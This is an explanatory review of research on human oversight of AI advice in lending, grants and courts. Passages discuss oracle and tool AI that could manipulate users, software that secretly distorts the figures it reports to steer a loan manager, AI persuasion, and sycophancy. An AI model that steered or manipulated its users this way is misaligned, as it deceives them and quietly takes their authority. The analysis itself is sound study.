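Confidence had the opposite association once the AI was on the screen, as experts who felt surer of their final estimate had moved further towards the AI's. Rosbach and colleagues suggest that feeling confident while using AI support may make people depend on it more, but people may instead feel surer because they have adopted the AI's number. Either way, a supervisor who asks a reviewer how sure he is may learn little about how carefully he checked.

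The cadets also switched to a wrong answer from the AI (a commission error) less often than the public. In the easier trials, where participants could see enough of the aircraft to check the advice, cadets did so in 3.9 per cent of trials and the public in 9.0 per cent. These percentages appear to include trials in which the AI was right. Counting only trials with wrong advice, and adjusting for differences such as age and knowledge of AI, Kahn and colleagues estimate rates of 8.3 per cent for cadets and 18.2 per cent for the public.

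The researchers suggest that military education and training with AI may explain why cadets and the public differed in how often they followed wrong advice, but acknowledge that their study cannot prove it. The academy selects its students, and the researchers surveyed the public in 2022 and the cadets in 2025, after chatbots had become common. The cadets were also better at the task, getting 77 per cent correct in practice rounds, compared with 52 per cent for the public. But their greater skill does not seem to explain the difference, since neither practice scores nor knowledge of AI predicted who would follow wrong advice.

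Kahn and colleagues also report that both groups rejected correct advice in about 45 per cent of trials, which would make under-reliance far more common than over-reliance. This figure is doubtful. It is based on 516 trials for the cadets and 1,592 for the public, about as many as one would expect if it included all the easier trials with an AI adviser, even those in which the AI agreed with the participant. If so, a cadet who identified an aircraft correctly and kept his answer after the AI agreed would count as having rejected good advice. Kahn and colleagues do acknowledge that their measure cannot separate distrust of the AI from confidence in one's first answer.

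Experts may also behave differently from the online workers in many experiments because they care about the task. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) found nine studies with evidence of automation bias and four without. All four studies without it involved experts on tasks that suited their work, and the studies that did find bias in such experts found much weaker evidence of it. Online workers often earn more by finishing quickly and have no stake in the answer, so experiments on them may exaggerate how often a loan officer or dispatcher with time to think would defer to AI.

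### Attitudes to AI

In the emissions experiment, the best predictor of a person's performance was their attitude to AI, which 1,230 of the participants had described in a survey a week earlier. Those who viewed AI less favourably caught more errors and were more accurate overall, although they also rejected more correct figures.

Suspicion helped in this experiment because four figures in seven were wrong, so the result does not mean that a bank should hire sceptics. If sceptics rejected 10 percentage points more of the wrong advice than enthusiasts did, and 5 points more of the right advice, they would be about 3.6 points more accurate in this experiment. With software that is right nine times in ten, they would be 3.5 points less accurate.

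People's stated views of AI may also differ from how they treat its mistakes. In *Why do experts miss AI's errors?*, Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos (2026) gave teachers identical student work with a deliberately wrong mark. They varied whether the mark was too harsh or too lenient and whether it was labelled as a person's or an AI's. Silicon Canals reports that 1,339 teachers in Greece took part, and describes a piece of work that deserved eight points but had received five. The screen showed everything the teachers needed to spot the mistake.

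Teachers in one study were more likely to let an unfairly harsh mark stand when they believed an AI had given it, according to Monash University's *Study finds people more likely to trust AI than humans*. The work and the mark were the same, so the label alone made the difference. Yet the title of Dolan (2026), *Teachers say they distrust AI but still accept its harsh grading mistakes*, indicates that these teachers did not claim to trust AI.

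The two experiments are compatible because Beck and colleagues compared people with different attitudes, while Goulas and colleagues compared how similar people treated two labels. A teacher may dislike the idea of AI in schools and still assume that a computer has added up the marks correctly. The direction of the error also matters when allocating scarce resources, because a harsh mark resembles a wrongly refused loan. If reviewers more readily correct a colleague's harshness than a machine's, applicants may find it harder to get a wrong refusal reversed after a bank introduces software.

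### Stakes and accountability

People can sometimes avoid a mistake by admitting that they do not know. *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro, 2026) reports five experiments on this with 3,132 people. According to IBM Think, the researchers asked participants six questions about small visual details in films, such as the colour of a team's uniform in *Bend It Like Beckham*, and always let them decline to answer. The researchers chose questions that the AI model got wrong almost every time.

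In one experiment, participants without AI answered correctly 27.5 per cent of the time, compared with 9.2 per cent for those who could consult it. Those with AI were wrong more often but more confident. They declined to answer only 3 per cent of the questions, while those without it declined 44 per cent. People also became much less willing to decline when the advice simply appeared on the screen.

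For a loan officer, declining to answer might mean leaving the bakery's file open until he has phoned the owner. If an AI recommendation makes him feel he already knows enough, he may never learn about the roadworks.

In three of the experiments, participants gained money for a right answer, lost it for a wrong one and got nothing if they declined to answer. With these incentives, they sought or followed the AI's advice less and answered more accurately, although those with AI still declined far less often than people without it. Beck and colleagues offered a £0.75 bonus to the most accurate tenth of participants, but it made no meaningful difference.

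The form of payment may explain this. Most participants in the emissions experiment could expect to miss the bonus however hard they tried. In the film experiments, each wrong answer had a cost, and people could also respond to the incentive by declining to guess. A stronger incentive could also do little to help someone who did not understand the rules for counting emissions.

Paying people for accuracy is different from holding them responsible. Kahn and colleagues cite research showing that people blame harmful inaction less than harmful action, even when the outcome is the same. Signing a recommended refusal can feel like letting something happen, while an override is plainly the officer's own act. If his manager asks him to explain only the overrides that went wrong, he has a reason to sign whatever the software recommends. Accountability for the result, whether or not he overrides,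 would encourage him to check the file. None of these experiments separates accountability for results from accountability for overriding.

### When people reject advice

Most of these experiments were designed to test whether people follow bad advice. In-Mind's *Why putting humans in the loop can make decision-making with AI worse* argues that this misses cases in which the AI is right and the person disagrees. Rejecting good advice can be just as harmful. Kahn and colleagues give the example of the USS Vincennes, an American warship that shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988. They write that its combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as civilian, but that the crew rejected this under extreme stress.

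Judges often reject advice. In many American courts, they receive a score that estimates how likely a defendant is to reoffend or miss a court date. *Man and Machine* (Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, 2026) reviews research on these scores, including the first randomised field trial, with a sample of 1,891. Judges who saw recommendations from a tool called the Public Safety Assessment followed them 70 per cent of the time. Their error rates were about the same as those of judges without the tool.

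Dyevre and Shahvaroughi find no sign in this research that judges rely too much on the scores. In a study of sentencing in Virginia, the scores' influence declined over time, the opposite of what Spatola's experiments would suggest. One possible reason is that a judge hears a case in open court and has to reach a view of it with or without a score.

Frequent overrides do not prove algorithm aversion, however. Ben-Michael and colleagues, who analysed the field trial, found that the tool's recommendations misclassified defendants more often than judges did alone, partly because the tool was too harsh. Rejecting 30 per cent of such advice may be reasonable. A judge can also accept a prediction but depart from the recommendation, since sentencing involves punishment and deterrence as well as risk. An official who sends generators to a district lower on the list may likewise accept the software's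 assessment of where need is greatest but believe that the district has waited too long.

Angelova and colleagues studied 62 judges and found that some outperformed the algorithm when they overrode it, while others did worse. Both groups used facts that the algorithm did not take into account, but only the better judges chose relevant ones. They were much less likely to release defendants whose cases included aggravating circumstances or a violent charge against an adult. The judges who did worse were more likely to jail people with an address in another state, although an out-of-state address did little to predict how a defendant would behave.

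In Virginia, judges tended to depart from the algorithm's advice and give a more lenient sentence depending on a defendant's age, marriage or job. Their departures also correlated with race, and resulted in longer sentences for Black defendants. An override can therefore introduce prejudice as easily as a relevant fact. Medical evidence suggests that relevant facts can help. In *Combining human expertise with artificial intelligence*, Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues found that additional contextual information improved radiologists' diagnoses, whereas AI predictions did not consistently do so.

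### How deference and aversion can both be true

Researchers often contrast Dietvorst's finding of algorithm aversion with a 2019 study by Logg and colleagues. Rosbach and colleagues report that people in that study moved on average about 45 per cent of the way from their own estimate to an algorithm's. People typically move only about 30 per cent of the way towards advice from other people. Researchers call this greater willingness to follow a machine "algorithm appreciation".

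The findings are compatible. Dietvorst's describes people who have seen an algorithm fail. Logg's shows that people gave algorithms more weight than they usually give other people, but 45 per cent may still be too little. Suppose that a person's estimate has a typical error of *h* and the algorithm's a typical error of *a*, that neither is systematically too high or too low, and that their errors are unrelated. The most accurate combination gives the algorithm this weight:

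*h*² / (*h*² + *a*²)

The best weight for a person to give an algorithm's advice is 50 per cent if the two are equally accurate, and 80 per cent if the algorithm's typical error is half as large as the person's. Someone who gives the more accurate algorithm a weight of 45 per cent may trust it more than they would trust a colleague and still rely on it too little.

People can give AI advice the right weight on average and still make bad decisions. The pathologists gave the AI's estimate a weight of about half, and moved towards it whether it was right or wrong, though less when it was poor. Someone who moves halfway towards every recommendation goes too far towards the bad ones and not far enough towards the good ones. Telling that person to trust AI more, or less, would reduce one kind of error and increase the other.

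*Designing Human-AI Collaboration* (Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky, 2026) found in an online fact-checking experiment that people gave the AI's predictions too little weight, mainly because they overestimated the accuracy of their own information. But they also put in less effort when the AI was confident. At the bank, an officer who sees a confident refusal may skim the file, miss the note about the roadworks and sign. On the next file, he may override a correct refusal because he has a strong hunch about the applicant, even though his opinion of the software hasn't changed.

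People may also be more likely to follow an AI's advice if they have not already formed their own view. The clinicians in Campagner and colleagues' studies gave a diagnosis before they saw the AI's, and they usually kept it. The cadets also answered first and seldom changed their minds. In the film experiments, people could consult the AI before answering, and many would otherwise have declined to answer. Capraro told IBM Think that they seemed to be outsourcing their judgement altogether, whereas people usually combine a human adviser's opinion with their own. But the people in these experiments may have had little opinion to combine. The studies differ in many other ways, so the comparison is only suggestive.

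### What planted errors cannot measure

Marcoccia and colleagues planted errors in almost all of the AI's advice, which let them isolate how people respond to wrong advice. Because they chose the error rate, their results do not show that access to AI makes people less accurate in general. If the same model had been right 95 per cent of the time, people who copied every answer would have scored 95 per cent, compared with the 27.5 per cent that participants scored on their own.

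The same caution applies to the results of a 359-person experiment reported in Futurism's *Just Giving Up*. Participants followed an AI's right answers 92.7 per cent of the time and its wrong answers 79.8 per cent of the time. In the formula, *d* is therefore 20.2 per cent and *f* is 7.3 per cent, a ratio of about 2.8. For yes-or-no decisions, a reviewer with these rates would reduce errors if the AI were right less than about 73 per cent of the time, and add errors if it were right more often.

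An employer also can't assume that its staff would catch errors at the rate an experiment finds. The film questions were about details that few people remember, so participants had little to check the AI's answer against, whereas a loan officer often has a file to consult. But people who see errors in half of the cases have more reason to stay alert than people who see one a month.

Rosbach and colleagues used a working AI's real errors instead of planting them. The AI had been trained on only one of the study's three image collections and made substantial errors on about half of the images, so their 7 per cent figure would not hold for a hospital with a better system. If the AI gave experts wrong advice a tenth as often and they stayed just as alert, the figure would fall below 1 per cent, but Lyell and Coiera's review suggests that they would probably become less alert.

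## How can a system that only advises steer the decision?

A system that only advises can steer a decision by choosing which options appear, in what order and with what figures beside them. Most experiments on deference begin after those choices have been made, with the advice already on the screen. A person can check everything shown carefully and still never see the option they would have preferred. This weakens the common safety argument that an AI that advises is safer than one that acts because a person decides whether to follow its advice.

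### The case for tools and oracles

Holden Karnofsky, then co-executive director of the charity evaluator GiveWell, made a well-known version of the argument in 2012, in a critique of the Singularity Institute. The charity's members expected a future AI to be vastly more intelligent than people and to pursue a goal, and they wanted to make sure the goal was harmless. Karnofsky thought they had neglected a simpler option, an AI that only advises. Google Maps plans routes far better than he could, he wrote, but it has no goal that tricking him would serve. It only scores the possible routes and displays the best one, which the driver is free to ignore.

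In his account, both kinds of AI first calculate which action would score highest on some measure. An "agent" then carries out that action, while a "tool" summarises the calculation for a person, including the action's likely effects and the other actions that scored well. *Tools versus agents*, a post about his distinction, describes a hypothetical AI that is asked to prevent human suffering and comes up with two plans, killing everyone and curing all diseases. A person who reads both plans before either is carried out can reject the first.

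Requiring a person's approval provides real protection even with ordinary software. If a fault makes the bank's model recommend refusing every applicant, no refusal goes out until an officer signs it, and he would probably notice the problem by the tenth. But Karnofsky's tool also shows its user the rival options and the reasoning. An officer who sees only "decline" and a few reasons still makes the decision, but he has little information to base it on.

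In *Thinking inside the box*, Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom (2012) examined a similar idea, the "oracle", an AI that only answers questions. They concluded that even an oracle poses considerable control problems. Armstrong later wrote in *Risks and mitigation strategies for Oracle AI* that an oracle could still trap or manipulate people, or that they might simply become dependent on it. He nevertheless considered oracles "strictly safer" than AI without such limits.

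Karnofsky insisted that his tool was not an oracle. The oracles people usually discussed were agents with their own goals, confined so that they could only talk, whereas a tool has no goals. This difference affects whether to expect deliberate deception, but it matters less to someone who receives a bad shortlist, because a ranking can steer her even if the software has no goal. In a related objection, a commenter on Karnofsky's post, *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)*, wrote that driving directions are probably harmless, but that the greatest benefits would come from large, complicated plans that people follow without really understanding them.

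### Why tools tend to become agents

In *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, the essayist Gwern Branwen accepted that tool AIs might be safer but argued that they would not last. His first reason is economic. If a person accounts for half the time each decision takes, better software can at most double the speed of the whole process, so a competitor who removes the person has a large advantage.

Human involvement can also start to reduce accuracy. Gwern describes "advanced chess", in which people played with the help of chess programs. At first, grandmasters chose most moves themselves and used the program to catch blunders. Later, players mainly chose among moves the programs suggested. From about 2007, he writes, games were increasingly decided by human mistakes, some as trivial as clicking on the wrong square. In terms of the earlier formula, the programs had become so accurate that players'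 overrides spoiled more moves than they corrected.

His second reason is that an AI that can act will also become better at giving answers, since it can choose which data to collect and how long to work on each problem. An agent can always do a tool's job by only reporting its answers, so he argues that the best agent should at least match the best tool.

The argument from speed is weak for a bank that takes a week over each loan, and much stronger for an ambulance service. Gwern concedes that regulation and fear of rare disasters may slow the change. Drexler (2019), in *Reframing Superintelligence*, also questioned the habit of picturing advanced AI as a single rational agent and argued for thinking of it as a set of services.

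A tool can also become an agent in a more mundane way. A system administrator commenting on Karnofsky's post said he usually writes a program that answers a question, then lets it act with as little human input as possible once its answers are reliable. A bank could likewise let its system decide small loans by itself after officers had signed every recommendation for a year. But officers who never read the files would produce the same record, so the bank could mistake their inattention for strong evidence that the system no longer needs review.

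Gwern also used Karnofsky's own example, Google Maps, to argue against him. Google Maps controls no cars, but so many drivers follow its advice that it changes the traffic and can make driving in an area worse.

### Five projects out of a hundred

Suppose a foundation receives 100 proposals and can fund one. Its software scores them all and sends the director the top five. She reads all five closely, phones two applicants and chooses the project the software ranked fourth. Nobody pressured her, and the foundation's records show that she overrode the software's first choice.

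Even so, she made the smaller part of the decision. The software cut the field by a factor of 20, from 100 to five, and she cut it by a factor of five, to one. If her favourite of the 100 was ranked sixth, she could not have found it however carefully she read the five files. Her override shows only that she controlled the choice within the shortlist.

How much she loses depends on how closely the software's criteria match hers. She loses nothing if they match perfectly. If the shortlist is unrelated to what she values, it is no better for her than five proposals drawn at random, and the best of them will on average rank about 17th of the hundred by her standards. (With *n* proposals and *k* places, the average is (*n* + 1)/(*k* + 1), here 101/6.) A consistent slant can do more damage than random selection. If the software gives weight to past publications, it might discard every first-time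 applicant, leaving a director who likes to back newcomers with none to choose from on the shortlist.

The shortlist also saves her time. At half an hour each, 100 proposals would take 50 hours, and she would probably skim most of them. The five on the shortlist take two and a half hours. A fair comparison would set her decision with the shortlist against the one she would have made in the same number of hours without the software.

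Ji (2026), in *The Illusion of Opting in AI-Mediated Consequential Decisions*, argues that this kind of authority begins before any final decision, when a system turns need into a predicted cost or merit into a score. People can then have plenty of options but no say in what counted as an option. Ji's argument is philosophical, with no experiment to measure the effect, and concerns life-changing choices more than budgets. But it draws attention to the ninety-five rejected applicants. Research on human oversight mostly examines whether the professional judged well, whereas Ji asks whether the people subject to the decision can question how the system framed it.

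### Order, defaults and summaries

A system that ranks options can keep some from being considered, even if it removes none. If an aid official has a ranked list of 60 requests for generators and time to study 20, she will probably start at the top, and the request in 45th place will go unread. The ranking then works as a shortlist whose length depends on how much time she has.

A default is the outcome or form entry that stands if the person changes nothing. A recommendation-only system cannot send a refusal, but its designers can have the form open with "decline" already selected. The officer then needs one click to agree and several to disagree. In the emissions experiment described earlier, people made fewer corrections when they had to enter the correct figure, and a preselected answer similarly adds work for anyone who disagrees. In a budget, the default might be the figure the software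 enters for each department. Officials are then likely to spend the meeting discussing changes to those figures, and a department that nobody mentions gets whatever the software proposed.

A summary has the most influence when the person deciding reads nothing else. Gwern reports Armstrong's warning that a summary may, without saying anything false, leave out a downside people would care about or present the suggestion as attractively as possible. A one-page summary of a forty-page proposal has to omit almost everything, and a director who reads only that page can't tell whether it leaves out a reason to reject the proposal.

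Language models seem more likely to omit the warning that correlation does not establish causation when the user wants advice. *When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution* (Okumura, 2026) tested four models on six scenarios in which the evidence showed a correlation but could not establish its cause. A foundation would face this problem if firms with its grants grew faster than others, because it might have chosen firms that were already growing. Okumura counted a response as cautious if it acknowledged that the evidence was insufficient, named a specific problem and proposed further checks.

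The models responded cautiously in 91.7 to 100 per cent of trials when asked for academic scrutiny, but in 6.7 to 18.3 per cent when asked for practical advice about the same data. When asked for a concrete recommendation or a rationale, they gave a cautious response one time in 200. They could evidently detect the problem, because a short request to reconsider the causal relationships restored the caution in 71.4 to 100 per cent of cases.

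Okumura tested what the models wrote, not whether the missing warnings changed anyone's decision. All six scenarios also concerned the use of generative AI in organisations. But officials who allocate money are far more likely to ask "what should we fund?" than to ask for a critique of the evidence, so they would tend to get the less cautious answer. The wording of the question deserves the same attention when officials use a chatbot to select grants for cancellation.

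### Confidence and agreement

A reader can use a stated confidence to decide how carefully to check a recommendation. Suppose a loan officer examines only the files for which the software reports less than 90 per cent confidence. This is a sensible use of his time if the figures are accurate. But if the software overstates its confidence by five points, he no longer examines the files that should have shown between 85 and 90 per cent, even though the recommendations themselves haven't changed. In the fact-checking experiment by Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky, people made less effort when the AI was confident, which suggests that readers respond this way even without such a rule.

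Sycophancy is a language model's tendency to agree with what its user seems to want. Okumura cites work by Sharma and colleagues (2024), who found it in several leading models and traced it partly to training on human feedback. People tend to rate answers that match their expectations above accurate ones, and training can pass that preference on to the model.

Suppose a director tells a chatbot that she is inclined to close the foundation's rural programme and asks for its view. It may give her three good reasons to close it, and a colleague who wants to keep the programme may get three good reasons for that. The answers make both of them surer of their first opinion, and if they mistake those answers for an independent check, they may skip a real one.

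### An algorithm that learns how its user reacts

Software could also adjust its advice to each user to get a particular decision. Xu and Dean (2023), in *Decision-aid or Controller?*, worked out mathematically when this is possible. Their main example is a loan manager who underrates high probabilities. If the software tells him that an applicant has a 0.8 chance of repaying, he acts as if the chance were 0.67, and so lends too cautiously. Software that has learned how he misjudges probabilities reports 0.94 instead, so that he acts as if the chance were 0.8.

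The example uses a formula from research on how people perceive probabilities. If *n* is the number the software reports and *y* the number the manager acts on, then

*y*/(1 − *y*) = *δ* × (*n*/(1 − *n*))^*γ*

The fractions are odds. *γ* measures how strongly he responds to differences in the reported odds, and *δ* measures how favourably he treats a particular group of applicants. This manager has *δ* = 1 and *γ* = 0.5, so he takes the square root of the odds. If the software reports a chance of 0.8, the odds are 4 to 1, but he treats them as 2 to 1, a chance of 0.67. To make him act as if the odds were 4 to 1, the software has to report 16 to 1, a chance of 0.94.

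*δ* may differ from one group to another. Xu and Dean describe a judge who is more lenient towards women when deciding whom to release before trial. To bring the judge to the same decision of 0.4 for a woman and a man, the software would report 0.27 for the woman and 0.64 for the man.

The software can steer a person to a target decision if at least one possible report would lead them to it. A manager who never treats a restaurant's chance of repaying as higher than 0.6, whatever the screen shows, cannot be steered to 0.8. Under the formula above, though, every decision between 0 and 1 has a report that would produce it.

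Past records can reveal the manager's habits if they include applicants who looked the same to him but received different scores, and if the other applicants vary enough. Software that has always reported its honest estimates will often have such records, because it uses details that he ignores. A bank could therefore run an honest system for a year and have the data it needs to start steering his decisions.

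These results are limits under ideal conditions. Xu and Dean assume that the algorithm starts with the right decision, that the manager reacts consistently and that he has no information the algorithm lacks. The last assumption excludes soft information, which is the main reason to have a loan officer. Suppose the officer knows that the roadworks outside the bakery have finished, and he starts approving more loans to shops on that street. The software detects only that he approves more than its scores justify. If it corrects for this as favouritism by lowering the scores, his approvals fall back to where they were. He still signs every decision, but the software has cancelled the effect of what he knew about the roadworks. Xu and Dean acknowledge that separating bias from private knowledge is difficult.

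### Correcting a bias or taking control

The manager who misreads 0.8 as 0.67 presumably wants to lend to people who will repay. Reporting 0.94 so that he reads it as 0.8 brings him closer to that aim, and he would have no reason to resist the adjustment if someone explained it to him. In this sense it corrects a bias. But the file now contains a false number, and a colleague who uses the 0.94 to set an interest rate will set the wrong rate. It would be more honest to show the manager how his past decisions compared with the results.

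The problem is different if the manager understands the figures but wants another outcome. Suppose he believes the bank should support local firms, so he doubles the odds for them, treating an applicant with true odds of 4 to 1 as 8 to 1. The software learns this and reports 2 to 1, which he doubles to 4 to 1, so the bank's preferred decision prevails. He keeps formal authority, but without his knowledge, effective authority has passed to the people who chose the software's target. The bank may be entitled to insist on its policy, particularly if he is favouring applicants of his own race. It could do so openly, by giving him a rule or taking the decision away from him. If it adjusts the scores in secret, it gets its policy while he remains answerable for decisions he did not really make, which Xu and Dean call "accountability laundering".

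This kind of control works only while the manager doesn't know about the adjustment. Once he discovers it, he can work back from the reported 2 to 1 to the true 4 to 1 and double that. The software then has to report even odds, he corrects for that too, and the reported figures move further from the truth with every round. Xu and Dean also adapt Crawford and Sobel's 1982 model of strategic advice to analyse what happens when both sides anticipate each other. The software can then convey only a range that contains the true figure, such as "between 60 and 80 per cent". The further apart the two sides' aims are, the less precise even the most informative advice can be. If they disagree completely, every applicant gets the same message and the manager learns nothing from it. A bank caught steering its managers could therefore also lose the benefit of its honest predictions.

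### Persuasion in conversation

Chatbots can also argue for a recommendation. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg and colleagues, 2026) compared AI with human persuaders in a series of studies. AI changed people's attitudes more than laypeople or elite competitive debaters did. The third study compared AI with 19 canvassers from a British fundraising firm, who had typically held about 10,000 such conversations in their careers. The canvassers shifted attitudes by 6.9 percentage points on average, and the AI shifted them by 5.9 points more (95 per cent confidence interval 4.3 to 7.5).

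The fourth study compared the AI with canvassers at raising donations of real money for charity. To learn how the AI obtained donations, the researchers asked people to rate their conversation partner on 14 statements, which covered seven possible reasons for giving, including emotion, anticipated regret and information about the issue.

The experts in these studies were doing the persuading, so the comparison shows how persuasive the AI was, not whether experts are harder to persuade than other people. The text-only format may have put the canvassers at a disadvantage, if much of their skill lies in talking to people. A grant officer is probably better protected than the people the AI tried to persuade, because she has a file to check claims against, rules to follow and colleagues who may ask for her reasons.

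The findings are more relevant to an official who discusses cases with a chatbot than to one who only sees a score on a screen. They are most relevant if the chatbot's operator has an interest in the outcome or, as could happen with computing power, the AI system itself has a stake in the allocation. The donation study is the closest to allocation, because people decided where money went. A direct test would have loan or grant officers discuss the same files with an AI that the experimenters had secretly instructed to favour some of the applicants.

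### Human advisers also filter

Staff were making shortlists for directors long before software did. A programme officer who reads 100 proposals and passes on five has as much power over the result as software that does the same, and may use it to help a friend. Staff also write the summaries, decide what goes first on the agenda and learn what their director likes to hear. Crawford and Sobel's model applies to any adviser who knows more than the person being advised and wants something different. If filtering alone took away a director's authority, directors who relied on staff would never have had any.

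This is a good reply to anyone who thinks a machine's shortlist takes authority from people in a new way. In some respects software is easier to supervise than a programme officer, who cannot forget the first reading of an application and start again. The foundation can keep the software's scores for all 100 proposals, change one detail in an application to see whether its rank changes, or rerun the whole list with less weight on publications.

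The reply is weaker where the software replaces several people. Five programme officers with different tastes will discard different projects, and one may argue for a proposal that the others dislike. A single model applies the same slant to all 100, and to applicants at every other foundation that uses it. The director has also had years to learn that one of her officers undervalues fieldwork, so she can allow for it when she reads his list. She has no such experience with new software, and the five good proposals in front of her give her no reason to ask about the rest.

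## Do loan officers and investors improve on AI recommendations?

A credit model may make better decisions than a bank's loan officers, and the officers may still improve the model's decisions. The officer in the earlier example was less accurate than the software, but he could still improve on its decisions by phoning applicants and choosing his overrides well. Lending is a good place to look for evidence on both points because a lender can measure the result of a loan in money, at least for the loans it makes.

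### Underwriters against an algorithm

Jansen, Nguyen and Shams (2025), in *Rise of the Machines*, used a randomised experiment in car lending to compare an algorithm with human underwriters, who decide whether to lend and on what terms. Loans underwritten by the algorithm earned 10.2 per cent more profit and had a 6.8 per cent lower default rate.

Underwriters and the algorithm did about equally well on simple, low-risk loans. On riskier and more complex ones, the underwriters' results got much worse while the algorithm's stayed fairly steady. This weakens the case for having software handle the easy loans and pass the hard ones to a person, since people fell furthest behind the algorithm on the hard ones.

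Some of the gap probably came from the underwriters' incentives. Jansen and colleagues found a bigger gap at thresholds where an underwriter's interests were more likely to conflict with the lender's. Chen, Cheng and colleagues (2026) report in *The Value of Man in AI + Man* that human underwriters had a reason to price loans too low, because a low price helped them win the customer. A lender could reduce that problem without buying any software by changing how it pays its underwriters.

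The limits on how much data a person can take in would be harder to fix. Chen and colleagues cite a 2022 study by Liu, in which a machine-learning model outperformed the loan officers of a Chinese small-business lender. The officers used fewer pieces of data than the model and gave more weight to the most striking ones.

These results would help a lender choose between people and software, but they don't show what an underwriter would do after seeing the algorithm's recommendation.

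### A slider for adjusting the machine's limit

Suppliers often deliver goods weeks before they are paid, which makes them lenders to their customers. *Machine + Man* (Costello, Down and Mehta, 2019) reports an experiment with 428 of these lenders, who all used a credit-scoring platform called Credit2B. Its neural network predicted whether each customer would pay late, and the platform turned the prediction into a score and a recommended credit limit.

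The researchers gave a randomly chosen half of the lenders a slider set to the recommended limit and invited them to move it up or down to reflect their expertise and private information. The other lenders saw only the score and the limit, but could still lend more or less than the model recommended. The experiment therefore compares more discretion with less, and Costello and colleagues state that it does not compare people with machines.

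Lenders with the slider increased their departures from the recommended limits by 18 per cent more than the others did. They moved credit between customers rather than lending more overall, probably because their budgets were fixed in the short run. Their average increase was much larger than their average cut, so they presumably cut many customers' limits slightly to raise the limits of a smaller group by a lot.

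On average, customers of the lenders with the slider improved more in their later payments and credit scores. But the slider reduced credit risk only among private firms with neither public financial statements nor social media accounts. It made no detectable difference for public companies or for private firms on social media. Costello and colleagues suggest that scoring models had begun to use sources well beyond financial statements, so human judgement had less to add.

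If they are right, what counts as soft information changes as models get new data. The bakery's roadworks would stop being soft information once somebody added a feed of street closures to the model. The experiment is also several years old, and lenders might have less room to improve on a current model.

The slider had a different effect when suppliers were competing for the same customer. In those cases, lenders with the slider ended up with worse credit risk than those without it, but gained more future sales orders. The model predicted only late payment, while the lenders may also have cared about sales. An auditor who measured only credit risk would count these overrides as mistakes, even though the extra sales might have justified them.

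Costello and colleagues warn that the experiment was short and that they could not observe why each lender moved the slider. Costello also sat on the platform's advisory board. The benefit is also hard to interpret because the slider gave lenders more freedom, while the instruction reminded them to think about what they knew. A bank might get some of the same improvement just by asking its officers, before they sign, whether they know anything about the applicant that isn't in the file.

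### A lender that brought its loan officers back

Chen and colleagues studied a small-business lender based in Zhejiang, in eastern China. Loan officers made its decisions from 2016 to 2020, and then an AI system decided every application alone until mid-2023. The company then brought people back to work with the AI, partly because regulators had capped its interest rates at 24 per cent, so it could no longer charge enough to cover the riskiest loans. It also wanted to reach a broader set of small businesses, for which soft information presumably mattered more.

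Under the new arrangement, the AI uses more than 20,000 variables to recommend whether to approve the loan. It also proposes an amount, an interest rate and a term, even when it recommends refusal. The company randomly assigns the application to a loan officer, who meets online for about half an hour with the applicant and the employee who took the application. The officer then decides and must write down the reasons.

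Chen and colleagues analysed 18,490 loans that 24 officers approved in 2024. The officers often departed from the AI's recommendations, though their decisions may still have been flawed. The AI had recommended refusing 60.9 per cent of these loans. On average, the officers approved a credit limit of 161,846 yuan where the AI had recommended 126,947, charged 14.5 per cent interest where it had recommended 18.2, and gave borrowers about eight months longer to repay.

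To measure what the officers added, Chen and colleagues calculated the profit on each loan, subtracted an estimate of what the AI's terms would have earned, and divided the difference by the amount borrowed. In one example, the AI recommended a limit of 100,000 yuan at 15.8 per cent, and the officer approved 200,000 at 13.8 per cent. The borrower took 100,000, half of the limit, so Chen and colleagues assume he would also have taken half of the AI's limit, or 50,000. The actual loan earned 5,933 yuan, and they estimate that the smaller one would have earned 3,491. They credit the officer with the difference, which is 2.44 per cent of the amount borrowed.

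By this measure the officers added an average of 0.2 per cent of the amount borrowed, but results varied widely, with a standard deviation of about 6 per cent. The average profit was 13,153 yuan per loan, against an estimated 12,109 under the AI's recommendations. The officers reduced the value of about 43 per cent of loans, and their worst decisions lost more than their best ones gained.

Whether the officers' average contribution is positive or negative depends on what one assumes about the loans the AI advised against. Chen and colleagues assume that, if the company had refused such a loan, it would have lent the money to somebody else at the previous month's average interest rate. The paper also has tables that use the AI's own proposed rate for every loan, including the ones it advised against. In those tables, which cover the same loans and officers, the average contribution is −0.5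 per cent and the median is almost zero. If the money would have sat idle after a refusal, the officers would get credit for the whole profit on each loan they made against the AI's advice, and their contribution would look much larger.

The measure also favours officers who lend more. In the example, the officer's loan earned 5.9 yuan for every 100 lent, and the AI's would have earned 7.0. His loan earned more in total only because he lent twice as much. If the company could have lent the other 50,000 yuan to a second borrower on the AI's terms, it would have earned 6,982 yuan in total, and the officer's contribution would change from a gain of 2.44 per cent to a loss of about 1.05 per cent. Chen and colleagues find that officers' apparent contribution depended mainly on how far they changed the loan amount, and less on their changes to the interest rate and term. Crediting the officer with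 the extra profit makes sense if the lender can easily borrow more, but not if it has a fixed amount to lend.

Larger loans also looked safe because hardly any borrowers defaulted. China does not allow personal bankruptcy, and the company's collectors may contact a borrower's relatives and business associates to shame him into paying. Chen and colleagues saw too few defaults to test whether the officers made default more likely. A lender in a country that allows personal bankruptcy could not assume that larger loans would be profitable.

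### The applications that disappeared

Chen and colleagues could observe only approved loans, because privacy rules bar the company from keeping records of rejected applications. They argue that this gap does not affect their estimate of what officers add to the AI, since officers rarely refuse a loan that the AI recommends. The missing applications would then mostly be ones that the AI and the officer both rejected, so the officer did not change the outcome.

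This depends on the company's own description of its officers, which can't be confirmed because the records no longer exist. If an officer refused a loan that the AI had recommended, neither the harm of refusing a sound loan nor the benefit of refusing a bad one would be visible. Even if the description is accurate, applications that both the officer and the AI refused would pull the officer's average contribution per application closer to zero, because the officer adds nothing in those cases.

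The 60.9 per cent figure is not the share of the AI's refusals that officers overturned. That share is unknown because the records omit the refusals that officers upheld. It would be a small minority if they upheld 50,000 and nearly all if they upheld 500. Without those cases, nobody can calculate how often officers rejected right advice or how often they rejected wrong advice, and both rates are needed for the review formula.

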